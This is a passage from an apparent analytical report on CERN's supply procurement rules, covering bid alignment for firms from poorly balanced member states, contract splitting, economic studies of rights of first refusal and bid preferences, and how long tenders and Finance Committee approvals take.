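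Outreach can do less about the firms that declined. Half of the recorded refusals in price enquiries were for technical reasons, such as requirements the firm could not meet or work outside its field. Another 36% were for general reasons such as lack of capacity, and only 14% concerned the procedure. CERN's project team proposed examining more closely which technical requirements are essential and which are only desirable. That could bring in more bidders from every country, including Switzerland, so it would not necessarily improve the balance.

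The liaison officers wanted outreach alongside limited tendering. They favored limited tenders for simple goods, such as items for CERN's stores, where newcomers could learn the procedures with fewer rivals. They wanted information days for complex purchases, where CERN might otherwise get too few bids.

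## Comparing bids and awarding the contract

CERN awards most supply contracts to the lowest compliant bid. Above 100,000 francs, however, a bidder from a poorly balanced country may win by matching that bid, which CERN calls alignment. The rule covers the larger price enquiries and every invitation to tender for supplies that CERN awards on price. *Selection and Adjudication Criteria for Supply Contracts* (CERN, 2025) gives the steps, and CERN's list of country statuses for the year from March 2026 still refers bidders to the rule. The 2017 rules already contained sections on alignment and splitting, and CERN's amendments that year added a procedure for rejecting abnormally low bids.

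### Which price counts

CERN compares bids on one of two prices. The FCA price ("free carrier") covers the goods until the seller hands them to a carrier. The DAP price ("delivered at place") also covers transport to the agreed destination.

CERN ranks the bids by FCA price unless the bid with the lowest FCA price has a delivered price more than 10% above the lowest delivered price from any bidder. In that case, it ranks all the bids by delivered price.

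Suppose a Finnish firm bids 1,000,000 francs FCA and 1,070,000 delivered, while a French firm bids 1,020,000 and 1,030,000. The ratio is 1,070,000 / 1,030,000, or about 1.04, so CERN compares the FCA prices and the Finnish firm comes first. CERN then pays 40,000 francs more for the delivered goods than the French firm would have charged. If the Finnish firm's delivered price were 1,150,000, the ratio would be about 1.12 and the French firm would come first.

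This gives distant factories a small advantage unrelated to their countries' returns. It can cost CERN up to 10% of the delivered price.

### Matching the lowest price

Five firms bid for a contract, and each would make all the goods in its own country. The countries' statuses are for the year starting in March 2026.

| Country | Bid (francs) | Above the lowest bid | Status | Cut needed to match |
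|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1,000,000 | – | Well balanced | – |
| Poland | 1,080,000 | 8% | Poorly balanced | 7.4% |
| Italy | 1,100,000 | 10% | Well balanced | Not invited to match |
| United Kingdom | 1,170,000 | 17% | Poorly balanced | 14.5% |
| Norway | 1,230,000 | 23% | Poorly balanced | Not invited to match |

The lowest bid comes from a well balanced country, so CERN must negotiate with the two lowest bidders from poorly balanced countries, provided their bids are within 20% of it. Here the limit is 1,200,000 francs. If the Polish bid had been the lowest, the Polish firm would have won at once.

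CERN asks the Polish firm to match 1,000,000 francs. If it agrees, it wins the contract. If it refuses and the British firm agrees, the British firm wins. If both refuse, the French firm wins. The Italian firm gets no chance to match, although it bid less than the British firm.

The Norwegian firm gets no chance to align its bid either, though Norway has the lowest return of the five countries. Even a bid of 1,190,000 francs, inside the limit, would not have helped, because two bidders from other poorly balanced countries had bid lower. Alignment doesn't depend on how far a country's return is below 1.0.

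CERN pays 1,000,000 francs whichever firm wins, unless it ranked the bids by FCA price. In that case it also pays for transport, and the 1.10 test covers only the lowest FCA bid. Delivery from a firm that wins by alignment could therefore cost CERN more than delivery from the French firm.

A firm that cuts its price to match must still meet every requirement. A firm just inside the 20% limit has to cut its price by about a sixth, which few manufacturers could do on a product with thin margins. The rules don't let the French firm respond by lowering its own price.

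### Goods from several countries

Many bids combine parts from several countries. CERN treats a bid as coming from a poorly balanced country if at least 60% of its value originates in one or more such countries. Otherwise it treats the whole bid as well balanced.

Suppose the Italian firm in the example would have goods worth 660,000 of its 1,100,000 francs made in Slovenia, a poorly balanced state. That is exactly 60%, so the bid would count as poorly balanced. The Polish and Italian firms would then be the two lowest such bidders, and CERN would no longer ask the British firm. If the Slovenian goods were worth 650,000 francs, or about 59%, the Italian bid would count as well balanced and CERN would still ask the British firm.

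The French firm could use the same test to keep rivals from matching its bid. If it had 60% of the work done in Germany, its bid would count as poorly balanced and win outright. Most of the money would then go to a poorly balanced country, as the rule intends, but up to 40% could still stay in France.

The test is easier to pass than its equivalent in limited tendering, because CERN counts all 24 poorly balanced countries on the 2026 list, including Germany. Parts from outside the membership do not count towards the 60%.

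CERN determines a country's status from the list enclosed with the tender documents, as it does in limited tendering. Spain was poorly balanced until the end of February 2026 and well balanced from 1 March, so a Spanish firm could have the right to match in one tender but not in the next.

### Bids that look too low

The lowest bid determines both the price to match and the 20% limit, so one very low bid can leave no firm eligible to match it. If the French firm had bid 880,000 francs, the limit would have been 1,056,000 francs, and CERN would not have asked even the Polish firm to match the bid.

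CERN can reject a bid that appears abnormally low, but it must first ask the firm to explain how it calculated the price. It rejects the bid if the firm misses the deadline for answering, or if the answer suggests that the bid does not meet the requirements, that the price is not economically viable, or that there is another substantial risk to the work. The criteria do not set a percentage at which a price becomes abnormally low, so buyers have to judge each case.

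That judgement can cost much more than alignment. If CERN rejected the French bid of 880,000 francs, the Polish bid of 1,080,000 would become the lowest and win outright. CERN would then pay 200,000 francs more. The rejection might still be right, since a contractor that loses money on every unit may deliver late or not at all.

### Splitting a contract

CERN may also split a contract among several bidders if this is technically feasible, either to balance returns or because it otherwise considers this to be in its interests. Unlike a parallel limited tender, splitting uses a single set of bids, and CERN chooses the suppliers after opening the bids.

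Suppose CERN needs 300 vacuum pumps from two suppliers and receives three bids for the full quantity: 2,000,000 francs from a Portuguese firm, 2,060,000 from a Swiss firm and 2,200,000 from a Danish firm. Portugal and Denmark are poorly balanced. The Portuguese firm is sure of a share because it bid lowest. CERN then invites the other bidders from poorly balanced states within 20% of the lowest bid, here only the Danish firm, to come as close as possible to 2,000,000 francs. If the Danish firm comes down to 2,040,000 and CERN accepts, the two firms share the order. With 60% for the Portuguese firm and 40% for the Danish one, the total is 2,016,000 francs, 0.8% above the lowest bid.

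If the first two bids are swapped, the Swiss firm asks 2,000,000 francs and the Portuguese firm 2,060,000. CERN invites the Portuguese and Danish firms to lower their prices. If they come down to 2,000,000 and 2,040,000, CERN divides the order between them, again for a total of 2,016,000 francs. The Swiss firm gets nothing, although it made the lowest bid.

If the Danish firm refuses to cut its price, CERN still needs a second supplier. It turns to the bidders it has not yet invited, starting with the lowest bid and ignoring both the country of origin and the 20% limit, and so selects the Swiss firm. CERN must give each chosen supplier at least as large a share as the next one in the original price order, so the Swiss firm, which would have received nothing if the Danish firm had agreed, gets at least 150 pumps, or half the order.

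When CERN splits a contract, it can invite every poorly balanced bidder within 20%, not just two as in alignment, so a firm in the Norwegian position with a bid of 1,190,000 francs would have had a chance. The suppliers do not have to match the lowest price, only come close enough for CERN to accept, and the criteria do not specify how close that is. Splitting can therefore raise the contract price by an amount that depends on CERN's judgement, while alignment leaves it unchanged.

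Using several suppliers can be useful even when industrial return does not matter. In its report for 2025, CERN said that its contracts for assembling detector modules for two experiments let it move work between contractors if one has quality or schedule problems. The experiments pay for most purchases of this kind, so balancing return was probably not the reason for using more than one firm.

### Awards without alignment

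Alignment does not apply when CERN awards a contract on best value for money, scoring quality as well as price. CERN already used this method for most on-site services. It needed the Finance Committee's advance approval to use it for supplies until the 2024 reform removed that step, as Hartley explained.

In October 2023, Lara described how CERN would score bids for supplies. Price would count for at least half of the score, and CERN would fix the quality criteria and their points before inviting tenders. Only bids that exceeded the minimum specification would earn quality points, and the country of origin would play no part.

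Earlier that year, Unnervik had wanted to keep alignment for best-value awards of supplies. But the leading bid in such an award is ahead on a mixture of price and quality, so a firm that matched its price might still have a lower score. CERN could have let that firm cut its price until the total scores were equal, though this would have been harder to explain to bidders. Instead it dropped the idea, and Horridge told industry after the reform that best-value awards have no alignment rule.

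This exception could become important in construction. CERN made its first best-value awards for construction contracts in 2025, including one for 28 vertical shafts that will connect underground galleries with the tunnel of the Large Hadron Collider. In Horridge's breakdown, civil engineering, building and technical services accounted for 82 million francs in 2023, or 30% of all supplies. If CERN awards more of this work on best value, alignment will apply to less of its spending.

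Purchases made with outside funds are also exempt, such as those CERN makes with donations or on behalf of another institute. Lara told her staff that these purchases are exempt because they do not count towards industrial return. The exemption also covers purchases paid for from an experiment's collaboration account, even if CERN contributes to the account.

According to Lara's final proposals, other purchases with mixed funding follow the ordinary rules. If an outside grant pays 900,000 francs of a 1,000,000 franc contract and CERN pays the rest, a firm can therefore win the whole contract by alignment, but only 100,000 francs will count towards its country's return.

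### How often alignment decides a contract

Unnervik called alignment a powerful tool that rarely applies. The table compares his counts with Lara's totals of price enquiries and invitations to tender.

| Year | Alignment cases | Tenders | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 8 | 260 | 3.1% |
| 2019 | 7 | 189 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 3 | 176 | 1.7% |
| 2021 | 5 | 166 | 3.0% |
| 2022 | 2 | 228 | 0.9% |
| Total | 25 | 1,019 | 2.5% |

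Unnervik did not define a "case". If he included tenders in which a firm refused to match, alignment decided even fewer contracts. But 2.5% understates how often the rule works when it can apply, because some of the price enquiries were probably below 100,000 francs and CERN awarded some contracts on best value. If none of the price enquiries were eligible, the share would be 25 of 378 invitations to tender, or 6.6%. The true figure for eligible tenders is probably between 2.5% and 6.6%.

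Alignment is probably rare because its conditions seldom occur together. Many winners come from well balanced countries, with firms in Switzerland, France and Italy alone providing about half of supplies by value in 2019–2022. But a typical price enquiry brings only about four bids, so there may be no poorly balanced bidder within the 20% limit, and a firm that is within it may be unable to afford the price cut. CERN would need to publish how many firms are offered alignment and how many refuse to show which of these matters more. If most firms refuse, a wider limit would achieve little, since the firms it added would need to make even larger cuts.

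Unnervik's counts stop at 2022. Lara said the full annual report for 2023 listed alignment cases, but her summary gave no total. The 2024 reform could have raised or lowered the number. More limited tenders and best-value awards would leave fewer contracts open to alignment, while any increase in the number of bids would make it more likely that one falls within 20%.

About five cases a year are too few to help a large contributor much. Even if British firms had won all 25 contracts, at 1 million francs each, they would have received 5 million a year, about a quarter of the UK's annual deficit. One such contract could matter a great deal to a small country. These direct gains don't include any effect on the prices firms quote because they know the rule exists.

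### The proposal for a third level

In March 2023, Unnervik proposed that firms from "very poorly balanced" countries, those with returns below 0.4, also be allowed to match a bid from a firm in a merely poorly balanced country if their own bid was within 20% of it.

If the French and Italian firms in the first example had not bid, the Polish firm's 1,080,000 francs would be the lowest bid and win outright under the present rules. Under the proposal, the limit would be 1,296,000 francs, so CERN would invite the Norwegian firm to match the Polish bid by cutting its price about 12%. The British firm would not be invited, because the UK's coefficient was just above 0.4 at the time.

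Unnervik wanted the change partly to compensate countries below 0.4, which would have lost business under his plan to open limited tenders to more countries. A right to match would have given them some of it back, and it would have applied in open tenders too. He had a precedent in DUNE, a neutrino experiment in the United States to which CERN contributes equipment. The Finance Committee had accepted alignment for DUNE with three levels: poorly balanced members, well balanced members and non-members.

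The drawback he listed was extra complexity for bidders and for CERN, which would arise even in the original example. The Norwegian bid is 23% above the French one but only 14% above the Polish one. If the Polish firm matched the French price, CERN would need a rule to decide which of the two gaps counted and whether the Norwegian firm could then match the price too. The Polish firm could cut its price by 80,000 francs and still lose the contract, and might not bother to cut it next time.

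Lara's proposals no longer included the third level in October 2023, and the 2025 criteria don't include it either. CERN did widen limited tendering, so countries below 0.4 now share that advantage with others, and they have no additional right to match to compensate. Norway and Israel have the same right to match as Germany.

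## Judging what a preference does to prices

Alignment may raise the prices CERN pays, even though CERN normally pays no more than the lowest offer. Firms set their prices with the rules in mind, so the lowest offer may be higher than it would have been if nobody could match it.

Economists call this kind of privilege a right of first refusal. A company may give one to a supplier it has worked with for years, and a business partner may have one when another partner sells a share. The holder has less reason to make a low offer, since it can wait and match someone else's. The other firms know this and may change their prices or decide that bidding is not worth the effort.

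### A tender with one favoured firm

Burguet and Perry (2008), in *Preferred Suppliers in Auction Markets*, analysed a tender with one favoured firm and n ordinary ones. Each firm knows its own production cost but only the range of the others' costs. The ordinary firms submit sealed prices, and the buyer then offers the contract to the favoured firm at the lowest of these prices. If the favoured firm declines, the lowest bidder wins.

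Suppose every firm's cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 800,000 and 1,000,000 francs. On a scale where 800,000 francs is 0 and 1,000,000 is 1, a cost of 900,000 is 0.5.

If nobody may match, n + 1 firms bid on equal terms. Each quotes its cost c plus a margin, and the bid b that earns it the most on average is

b = c + (1 − c) / (n + 1)

A firm with a cost of 900,000 francs therefore bids 950,000 against one rival and 920,000 against four.

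If one of the firms can match the lowest bid, b, it will take the contract at that price whenever its own cost is below b. The ordinary firms therefore have to beat its cost, which is lower than any bid it would have made. When costs are evenly spread, this doesn't lead them to cut their prices.

To see why, compare an ordinary firm's chances of winning. A normal rival bids above b with probability (1 − b)(n + 1)/n, while the favoured firm's cost is above b with probability 1 − b. The chance of beating all n rivals with a bid of b is therefore

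without the right to match: ((n + 1)/n)ⁿ × (1 − b)ⁿ

with the right to match: ((n + 1)/n)ⁿ⁻¹ × (1 − b)ⁿ

The right reduces an ordinary firm's chance of winning by the fraction 1/(n + 1), whatever the firm bids. The firm picks the bid b that maximises its profit on the contract, b − c, times its chance of winning. Reducing every chance in the same proportion doesn't change which b is best. *The Effect of Corruption on Bidding Behavior in First-Price Auctions* (Arozamena and Weinschelbaum, 2004) and *On Cheating in Sealed-Bid Auctions* (Porter and Shoham, 2004) prove the same result for a dishonest version of the right, in which one bidder secretly sees the other bids before settling its own.

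The expected price still rises, because the favoured firm's bid no longer helps to lower it. Without the right, the lowest of the n + 1 costs averages 1/(n + 2), and the formula for b then gives an expected price of 2/(n + 2). With the right, only the n ordinary firms set the price. Their lowest cost averages 1/(n + 1), so the expected price is (2n + 1)/(n + 1)². The table converts both prices back into francs.

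| Bidders, including the favoured firm | Expected price without the right | Expected price with the right | Rise | Chance that the favoured firm wins | Chance that a costlier producer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 933,300 | 950,000 | 1.8% | 75% | 25% |
| 3 | 900,000 | 911,100 | 1.2% | 56% | 22% |
| 4 | 880,000 | 887,500 | 0.9% | 44% | 19% |
| 5 | 866,700 | 872,000 | 0.6% | 36% | 16% |
| 10 | 836,400 | 838,000 | 0.2% | 19% | 9% |

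Suppose a French firm's only rival for a contract is a Portuguese firm with the right to match its bid. The French firm's cost is 840,000 francs, and it bids 920,000. The Portuguese firm's cost is 900,000, so it matches the bid and wins. In an ordinary tender it would have bid 950,000 and lost. CERN pays 920,000 either way, but the goods cost 60,000 francs more to make.

If the Portuguese firm's cost is 800,000 francs, it would have won an ordinary tender with a bid of 900,000, but with the right to match it collects 920,000. CERN's whole loss comes from cases like this, where the favoured firm would have won anyway. A buyer could not identify these cases from the records, because the favoured firm also bids high and then matches when it would have lost an ordinary tender.

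With two bidders, the right raises the favoured firm's expected profit from 33,300 to 58,300 francs and halves its rival's to 16,700. CERN pays 16,700 francs more on average, of which 8,300 goes on unnecessary production costs. Burguet and Perry proved that, for other cost patterns too, the favoured firm does better than in an ordinary tender and each rival does worse.

These sums may explain why governments like the rule. A country that pays 5% of CERN's budget bears about 800 of the extra 16,700 francs, while its firm gains 25,000. The members as a whole lose, because the favoured firm gains less than CERN and the other firm together lose.

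### How well the model fits CERN

The model leaves out CERN's 20% window. With the costs assumed here, the window would make no difference in a tender with six or fewer firms, because the favoured firm could bid 1,000,000 francs, the highest price that makes sense, and still be within 20% of the lowest bid. If costs ranged from 600,000 to 1,000,000 francs, a firm that bid high could easily fall outside the window. It would have to bid lower, and the price would rise less than in the table.

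The model also has only one favoured firm, whereas 24 countries are poorly balanced on CERN's current list. CERN first asks the lowest bidder from these countries to match the lowest bid, so two such firms in the same tender have a reason to undercut each other. In Porter and Shoham's model, every bidder has some chance of seeing the others' bids, and those who see them can outbid one another. The seller loses nothing if all bidders can see the bids, and loses most if each has an even chance of seeing them. In the example's francs, that largest loss is about 8,000 with two bidders and 5,300 with five. The result applies only loosely to CERN, whose rules allow one round of matching, but it suggests that a right shared by many firms need not cost more than one held by a single firm.

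Bidders at CERN usually don't know whether they face a favoured rival, because they have the list of poorly balanced countries but not the names of the other firms. Arozamena and Weinschelbaum modelled this case by assuming that bidders know only the probability that a favoured rival can match their bid. When costs are evenly spread, this probability doesn't change the bids, so the expected price rises in proportion to how often a favoured firm takes part.

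CERN's own figures allow a rough check of the model. If favoured firms held back and waited to match, as the model assumes, matching would decide 36% of tenders with five bidders. From 2018 to 2022 it decided at most 6.6% of the tenders to which it could apply. At that rate, fewer than one tender in five would include a firm that behaves as the model assumes, and the average price would rise by about 0.1%, or 110,000 francs on purchases of 100 million. The true figure could be higher, because the count of alignment cases leaves out firms that pad their bids slightly, knowing they have a second chance, and still win outright. Even so, these counts give little support for a large effect.

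### Who decides to bid

A change in the number of bidders could easily affect prices more than the right to match. Before a firm works out its cost, it can expect to earn about 6,700 francs from an ordinary tender with five bidders. If one of the other four may match the lowest bid, the firm can expect only 5,300. A firm that would spend 6,000 francs on preparing its bid would then do better to stay out.

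If one ordinary firm drops out of a tender with five bidders, the expected price rises from 872,000 to 887,500 francs. That increase is about three times the 5,300 francs that the right adds when all five firms bid.

But the right can also attract a bidder, because it raises the favoured firm's expected profit from 6,700 to 14,700 francs. Suppose a Norwegian firm would not bid without it, leaving CERN with four ordinary bids and an expected price of 880,000 francs. If the right persuades the firm to bid, the expected price falls to 872,000, because the other four face one more rival. So alignment saves CERN money when it attracts an extra bidder, but costs it money when the favoured firm would have bid anyway. CERN has not published anything that would show which happens more often.

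### When rivals change their prices

The result that rivals don't react depends on evenly spread costs. An ordinary firm has a reason to bid lower against a favoured firm, which is harder to beat. It also has a reason to bid higher, because each franc it takes off its price now lets it beat the rival at fewer additional cost levels. Which effect is larger depends on the chance that a rival's cost is above a given level c, divided by the density of costs at c. If that ratio falls in a straight line as c rises, as it does with evenly spread costs, the two effects cancel.

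Arozamena and Weinschelbaum showed that, under most standard bell-shaped distributions, a right to match makes the ordinary bidders compete harder, which in a tender means lower bids. The buyer still does worse overall in the cases economists call regular, which include most of the usual distributions. If all bidders are alike and the buyer must award the contract, it can do no better on average than to let the cheapest producer win, and a right to match sometimes prevents that. The paper also describes an exception, a sale with two bidders and a small chance of extremely high valuations, where the right raised the seller's average revenue from 3 to 3.74 because the other bidder offered so much more.

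Firms may also share the same uncertainty, such as the future price of copper or the difficulty of meeting a new specification. An ordinary firm then wins only if the favoured firm has seen its price and declined to match it, which suggests that the price was too low. Bikhchandani, Lippman and Ryan (2005) found in *On the Right-of-First-Refusal* that the right makes this "winner's curse" worse for the other bidders, and that the holder often gains less than the seller loses. The problem is probably more serious for CERN than for a buyer of standard goods, because CERN buys many things that nobody has built before.

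Some studies are more favourable to the right of first refusal, but they usually measure the combined gain of the buyer and the favoured firm. Choi (2009), in *A Rent Extraction Theory of Right of First Refusal*, found that the two gain jointly because the right takes profit from a third party. Burguet and Perry reached the same conclusion for any number of suppliers, under certain assumptions about costs. The buyer gets a share of that gain only if the favoured firm pays for the right. In *Preferred Suppliers in Asymmetric Auction Markets*, Perry and Burguet proposed auctioning the right before the tender, which would leave the buyer better off even if the stronger supplier won it. CERN assigns the right by nationality and receives no payment for it, though it may gain goodwill from the governments that fund it.

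### Favouring the weaker bidder

So far, all the firms have been equally likely to have low costs. If one group usually has higher costs, favouring that group can lower the price. McAfee and McMillan (1989) made this argument in *Government procurement and international trade* about price preferences, which let a domestic firm win even if its bid is a few per cent higher than a foreign firm's. At the time, the United States gave its own firms a 6% preference in ordinary purchases, and Canada gave 10%.

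A preference has a cost when the weaker firm wins at a higher price. But it also presses the stronger firm, which can no longer win with a bid just under its rival's. McAfee and McMillan showed that a buyer who wants to pay as little as possible should not simply choose the firm with the lowest cost c. It should choose the firm with the lowest value of

c + G(c) / g(c)

G(c) is the probability that a firm from the same group has a cost of c or less, and g(c) is the density at c. The second term is the profit the buyer has to leave the winner because only the winner knows its real cost. Suppose foreign firms' costs are evenly spread from 100 to 200 and domestic firms' costs from 110 to 220. For evenly spread costs, G(c)/g(c) is c minus the lowest possible cost. A foreign firm with a cost of 150 then scores 200 and a domestic firm with a cost of 154 scores 198, so the domestic firm should win.

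Their simulations used cost ranges of this kind. The best preference was about a third of the average cost gap, almost regardless of the number of bidders. With two domestic and two foreign bidders and a 10% gap, a preference of 3.8% lowered the expected price by 0.2%, from 146.52 to 146.25. With a 50% gap, the best preference was 16.6% and saved 1.5%. With 15 bidders on each side, the size of the preference hardly mattered.

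Favoring the wrong group of bidders raises the price more than favoring the right group lowers it. In a case McAfee and McMillan examined, two domestic firms bid against five foreign ones, and the domestic firms were already 10% cheaper. Giving the domestic firms a 25% preference raised the price by 9.6%.

A right to match can have a similar benefit. Lee (2008), in *Favoritism in asymmetric procurement auctions*, found that in tenders with two unequal bidders, the buyer prefers to give the right to the weaker bidder and can gain by doing so.

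It is unclear how much of this applies to CERN, because a low return coefficient doesn't mean high costs. Germany is poorly balanced, but its engineering firms are not weak competitors. Other countries may have a low return because their firms have never heard of CERN or because freight from there is expensive. The argument fits best where a Swiss or French supplier has a real advantage from being nearby and knows that few others can bid as low. A poorly balanced firm with the right to match its price may then make it bid lower. To identify such cases, CERN would have to know the costs of well balanced and poorly balanced firms for each product, but it uses the same statuses for vacuum pumps and software.

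Cole, Davies and Kaplan (2017), in *Protection in government procurement auctions*, questioned the use of price preferences by showing that a tariff on foreign bids can give the same protection as any such preference. Unlike a preference, a tariff also raises money for the government when a foreign firm wins. CERN cannot levy tariffs on its member states' firms, so its practical choice is between a price preference, a right to match and a closed tender.

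### Bid discounts on Californian roads

California gives small firms a 5% preference on state-funded road contracts. If the lowest bid from a large firm is 1,000,000 dollars, a small firm can win with a bid of 1,040,000, and the state pays that full amount. *Are bid preferences benign* (Marion, 2007) compared these contracts with federally funded ones in California, which carry no such preference, and found that the state paid 3.8% more in the auctions with the preference. Marion attributed the increase to large firms that stopped taking part.

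Krasnokutskaya and Seim (2011), in *Bid Preference Programs and Participation in Highway Procurement Auctions*, got a smaller figure for the same programme. They used 697 state-funded projects from 2002 to 2005 to estimate what firms spend on preparing a bid and on doing the work, and simulated the auctions without the preference. With the preference, the state paid within 1.5% of what it would have paid without it. The preference changed the winner in only 5% of projects, but it moved between 5% and 12% of profits from large to small firms on typical projects.

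The two estimates have different weaknesses. Marion compared real prices, but state and federal projects may differ in ways that are hard to measure. Krasnokutskaya and Seim compared each project with itself, but one side of the comparison came from a model. Both studies found that firms' decisions about whether to bid matter a great deal. In the model, for one common type of project, a discount large enough to meet California's goal of giving small firms 25% of the money would raise the price by only 0.23% if the number of bidders stayed fixed, but by 7.8% if large firms could respond by not bidding.

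They also found that, for this type of project, a smaller discount of about 20% would meet the target because it would draw in more small firms, though it would still cost 3.2%. If they had ignored changes in participation, a discount of about 20% for small firms would have looked like the cheapest policy. When they accounted for those changes, the cheapest policy was a 50% discount for large firms, even though the programme is meant to help small ones.

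CERN does not use a price preference in ordinary tenders. Alignment avoids a direct payment like California's extra 40,000 dollars and makes it easier for CERN to tell delegates that it paid the lowest price. But a right to match helps firms with higher costs less than a discount would.

A discount written into the rules can also have little effect in practice. *Affirmative Action as a Cost Cutting Tool in Procurement Markets* (Mummalaneni, 2023) examines public purchasing in Virginia, where buyers may choose a small, women-owned or minority-owned vendor that isn't the cheapest. Most buyers were unwilling to pay more to do so. CERN's buyers don't have this choice, because CERN has to offer alignment whenever its conditions are met.

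### What reserved sales cost

Limited tendering resembles what American agencies call a set-aside, a sale or purchase open only to a chosen group. In principle it can help the buyer. *Set-Asides and Subsidies in Auctions* (Athey, Coey and Levin, 2013) gives an example from the seller's side. One large firm values an object at anything between 0 and 30, and two small firms value it at anything between 0 and 10. Taking part costs each firm 0.75. The small firms know they would probably lose, so they don't take part, and the large firm wins at a price of zero. If the seller excludes the large firm, both small firms take part and the expected price is 3.33. But if there were two large firms, the expected price would be 10 without any restriction, and the set-aside would lose the seller money.

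A CERN product for which one Geneva supplier dominates might be like the first case. In most markets the restriction probably hurts, as it did in the timber sales that Athey and colleagues studied. Their data cover 1,330 tracts that the US Forest Service sold in California between 1982 and 1989, 163 of them only to small businesses. Average prices in the reserved sales were about 5% lower, but that difference was not statistically significant, and the tracts themselves may have differed. Athey and colleagues therefore estimated a model on the unrestricted sales alone and used it to predict the reserved ones, which is a better test than most such models get. Its predictions were within 5% of the actual number of bidders and within 2% of the actual price.

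They concluded that reserving a sale for small firms cost the Forest Service about 5% of its revenue and reduced efficiency, the total value created by the sale, by 17%. The revenue loss would have been 30% if the average number of small firms taking part had not risen from 2.6 to 4.7.

Opening all the sales and giving small firms a 6% advantage in bidding would have cost much less than the actual policy. Small firms would have bought as much timber as they did, prices would have been 4% higher, and large firms' profits would have fallen by less than 2%. The advantage worked because small firms were weaker bidders in the larger sales, which is a condition of McAfee and McMillan's argument. In the Californian road auctions, small and large firms often had similar costs, so there was less to gain from favoring small firms.

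McAfee and McMillan had already simulated both policies. With four domestic bidders, two foreign bidders and a 10% cost gap, the expected price was 137 under a 10% preference and 154, or 12% higher, when the foreign firms were excluded. With only two domestic bidders, excluding the foreign firms raised the price by 25%.

These figures allow a guess at what limited tendering could cost CERN. It expects to limit no more than 15% of its tenders by value, which would have been about 40 million francs of supplies in 2023. If limited tenders cost 5% to 12% more than open ones, CERN would pay an extra 2 million to 5 million francs a year, or roughly 1% to 2% of its spending on supplies. Its price limits for parallel tenders may keep the cost lower. The range is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because a 1985 timber sale is a poor guide to the price of a power converter. It is still far above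 the 0.1% that alignment might cost.

Athey and colleagues also found a cheaper way to reserve sales for small firms. They used their model to pick the tracts where excluding large firms would do the least harm per unit of timber that went to small ones. With 197 sales selected this way, revenue was about the same as with no preference. CERN could do something similar by limiting tenders mainly for products where it already gets good bids from several low-return countries. Its guideline of four or six potential bidders is a step in this direction, but it considers only the number of firms, and four firms with outdated factories offer little protection against a high price.

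A price preference would give CERN less control than a limited tender over where the money goes. In the timber simulations, small firms almost never got much less timber with a 6% advantage than with reserved sales, because luck evened out over more than a thousand sales. CERN issues only about a hundred invitations to tender a year, for very different products. A country like Norway might go several years without winning a contract, and a good long-run average probably wouldn't satisfy its delegate.

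### How CERN could measure the cost

CERN could copy Marion's comparison, because its purchases with outside money are exempt from alignment. If alignment raises prices, winning bids should be higher relative to the buyers' advance estimates in ordinary tenders than in exempt ones. The same comparison would work for limited and open tenders.

Such a comparison would not be conclusive, because exempt purchases are often unusual detector parts and buyers may choose to limit tenders for which they expect good bids. The samples would also be small. If winning bids typically differ from the estimate by 20%, a comparison of 100 tenders of each kind would have a margin of error of more than 5 percentage points. That might be enough to detect limited tenders costing 12% more, but not a price rise of 0.6%, let alone 0.1%. For alignment, the number of bidders is therefore a more promising measure than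 the price.

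## Checking the effect on time, competition and suppliers

CERN publishes more about how long its tenders take than about what its preferences cost. Lara estimated that a purchase takes nine to twelve months if it needs a market survey and an invitation to tender, and that a price enquiry takes about three. Approval by the Finance Committee adds roughly three months. Her estimate of nine to twelve months was for purchases of 200,000 to 400,000 francs, which did not normally need that approval, so a contract of several million francs probably takes a year or more.

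Some of that time goes to balancing return, some to oversight by the member states, and some to work that any careful buyer would have to do. The 2024 reform helps to separate these three uses of time because it shortened many tenders but left the preferences in place.

### Faster tenders with the same preferences

Most of the old thresholds dated from 1965, and Hartley pointed out that Swiss prices had risen fivefold since then. The reform doubled all but one.

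| Rule | Before June 2024 (francs) | Since June 2024 (francs) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff may place orders themselves | below 1,000 | below 2,000 |
| CERN needs three bids, and the Procurement Service runs the price enquiry | from 5,000 | from 10,000 |
| CERN needs a market survey and an invitation to tender | from 200,000 | from 400,000 |
| Finance Committee approves a competitive award | above 750,000 | above 1,500,000 |
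| Finance Committee approves an award without competition | above 200,000 | above 200,000 |

Doubling the thresholds is modest by 1965 standards. Members then contributed 126.4 million francs a year, and Lara calculated that the committee's threshold was 0.6% of that. The same share of today's budget would be 7.2 million francs. CERN's *Group meeting (March 2024)* (2024) reports that some delegates asked why CERN did not raise the thresholds further.

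In 2025, CERN used a price enquiry for 65 purchases that would have needed a full tender under the old rules. CERN said these enquiries typically took three months, compared with an average of nine for a full tender. Alignment and limited tendering still apply to price enquiries of this size, so neither can explain the six months CERN saved on each purchase.

These purchases no longer went through a market survey, so liaison officers lost the chance to add firms at that stage. CERN partly made up for this by announcing price enquiries above 200,000 francs on its website in advance.

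Lara had expected far fewer purchases to take the shorter route. She counted 17 market surveys in this price range in 2022 and only 8 in 2023. The 65 purchases may reflect a busy 2025, when CERN was preparing for a long shutdown of its accelerators. Buyers may also now be keeping orders below 400,000 francs to avoid a full tender. CERN was already watching for a similar practice among small orders in 2023, when Lara told her staff about checks for purchases that had been split into smaller ones.

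### Waiting for the Finance Committee

The Finance Committee met on 20 March, 19 June, 25 September and 11 December in 2024, according to the agendas in CERN's *Session Program* (2024) and *Report of Contributions* (2024). The meetings were 11 to 14 weeks apart. A contract that is ready just after one meeting has to wait for the next, which is probably why CERN warned its project teams that approval could add up to 12 weeks.

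The delegates spend little of that time on any one contract. Lara's figures imply that they received about 75 award documents in 2023, or about 19 per meeting. In September 2024, CERN set aside 40 minutes for new awards, which would allow about two minutes for each of 19 documents. The delegates presumably read the documents beforehand, and some concern routine work, such as the contract for renovating sanitary blocks that CERN asked the committee to approve in December.

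Preparing each document takes CERN's staff much longer, and Lara estimated that it involves about 15 people. She expected the higher threshold to remove about 12% of the documents based on 2023 data, or 19% based on five years of data. In those five years, 98 of the 228 documents concerned contracts worth between 750,000 and 3 million francs. A threshold of 3 million would therefore have removed 43% of the documents, and the committee would still have approved every larger contract.

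The 2017 rules also contained a faster procedure for urgent contracts. If waiting for the next meeting would harm CERN's interests and the committee's chair agreed that the case was urgent, CERN e-mailed the proposal to the delegations, which had three working days to answer. Only those that answered in time counted as present, and the usual quorum and majority applied. Outsiders can't tell whether the 2024 rules kept this procedure, because the current Financial Rules are behind a login, according to CERN's *FAP official documents* page.

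If delegates could decide an urgent case in three working days, most of the three months is waiting time. CERN could shorten the wait for routine awards by having delegates vote by e-mail, and they would keep their veto.

### Comparing CERN with other laboratories

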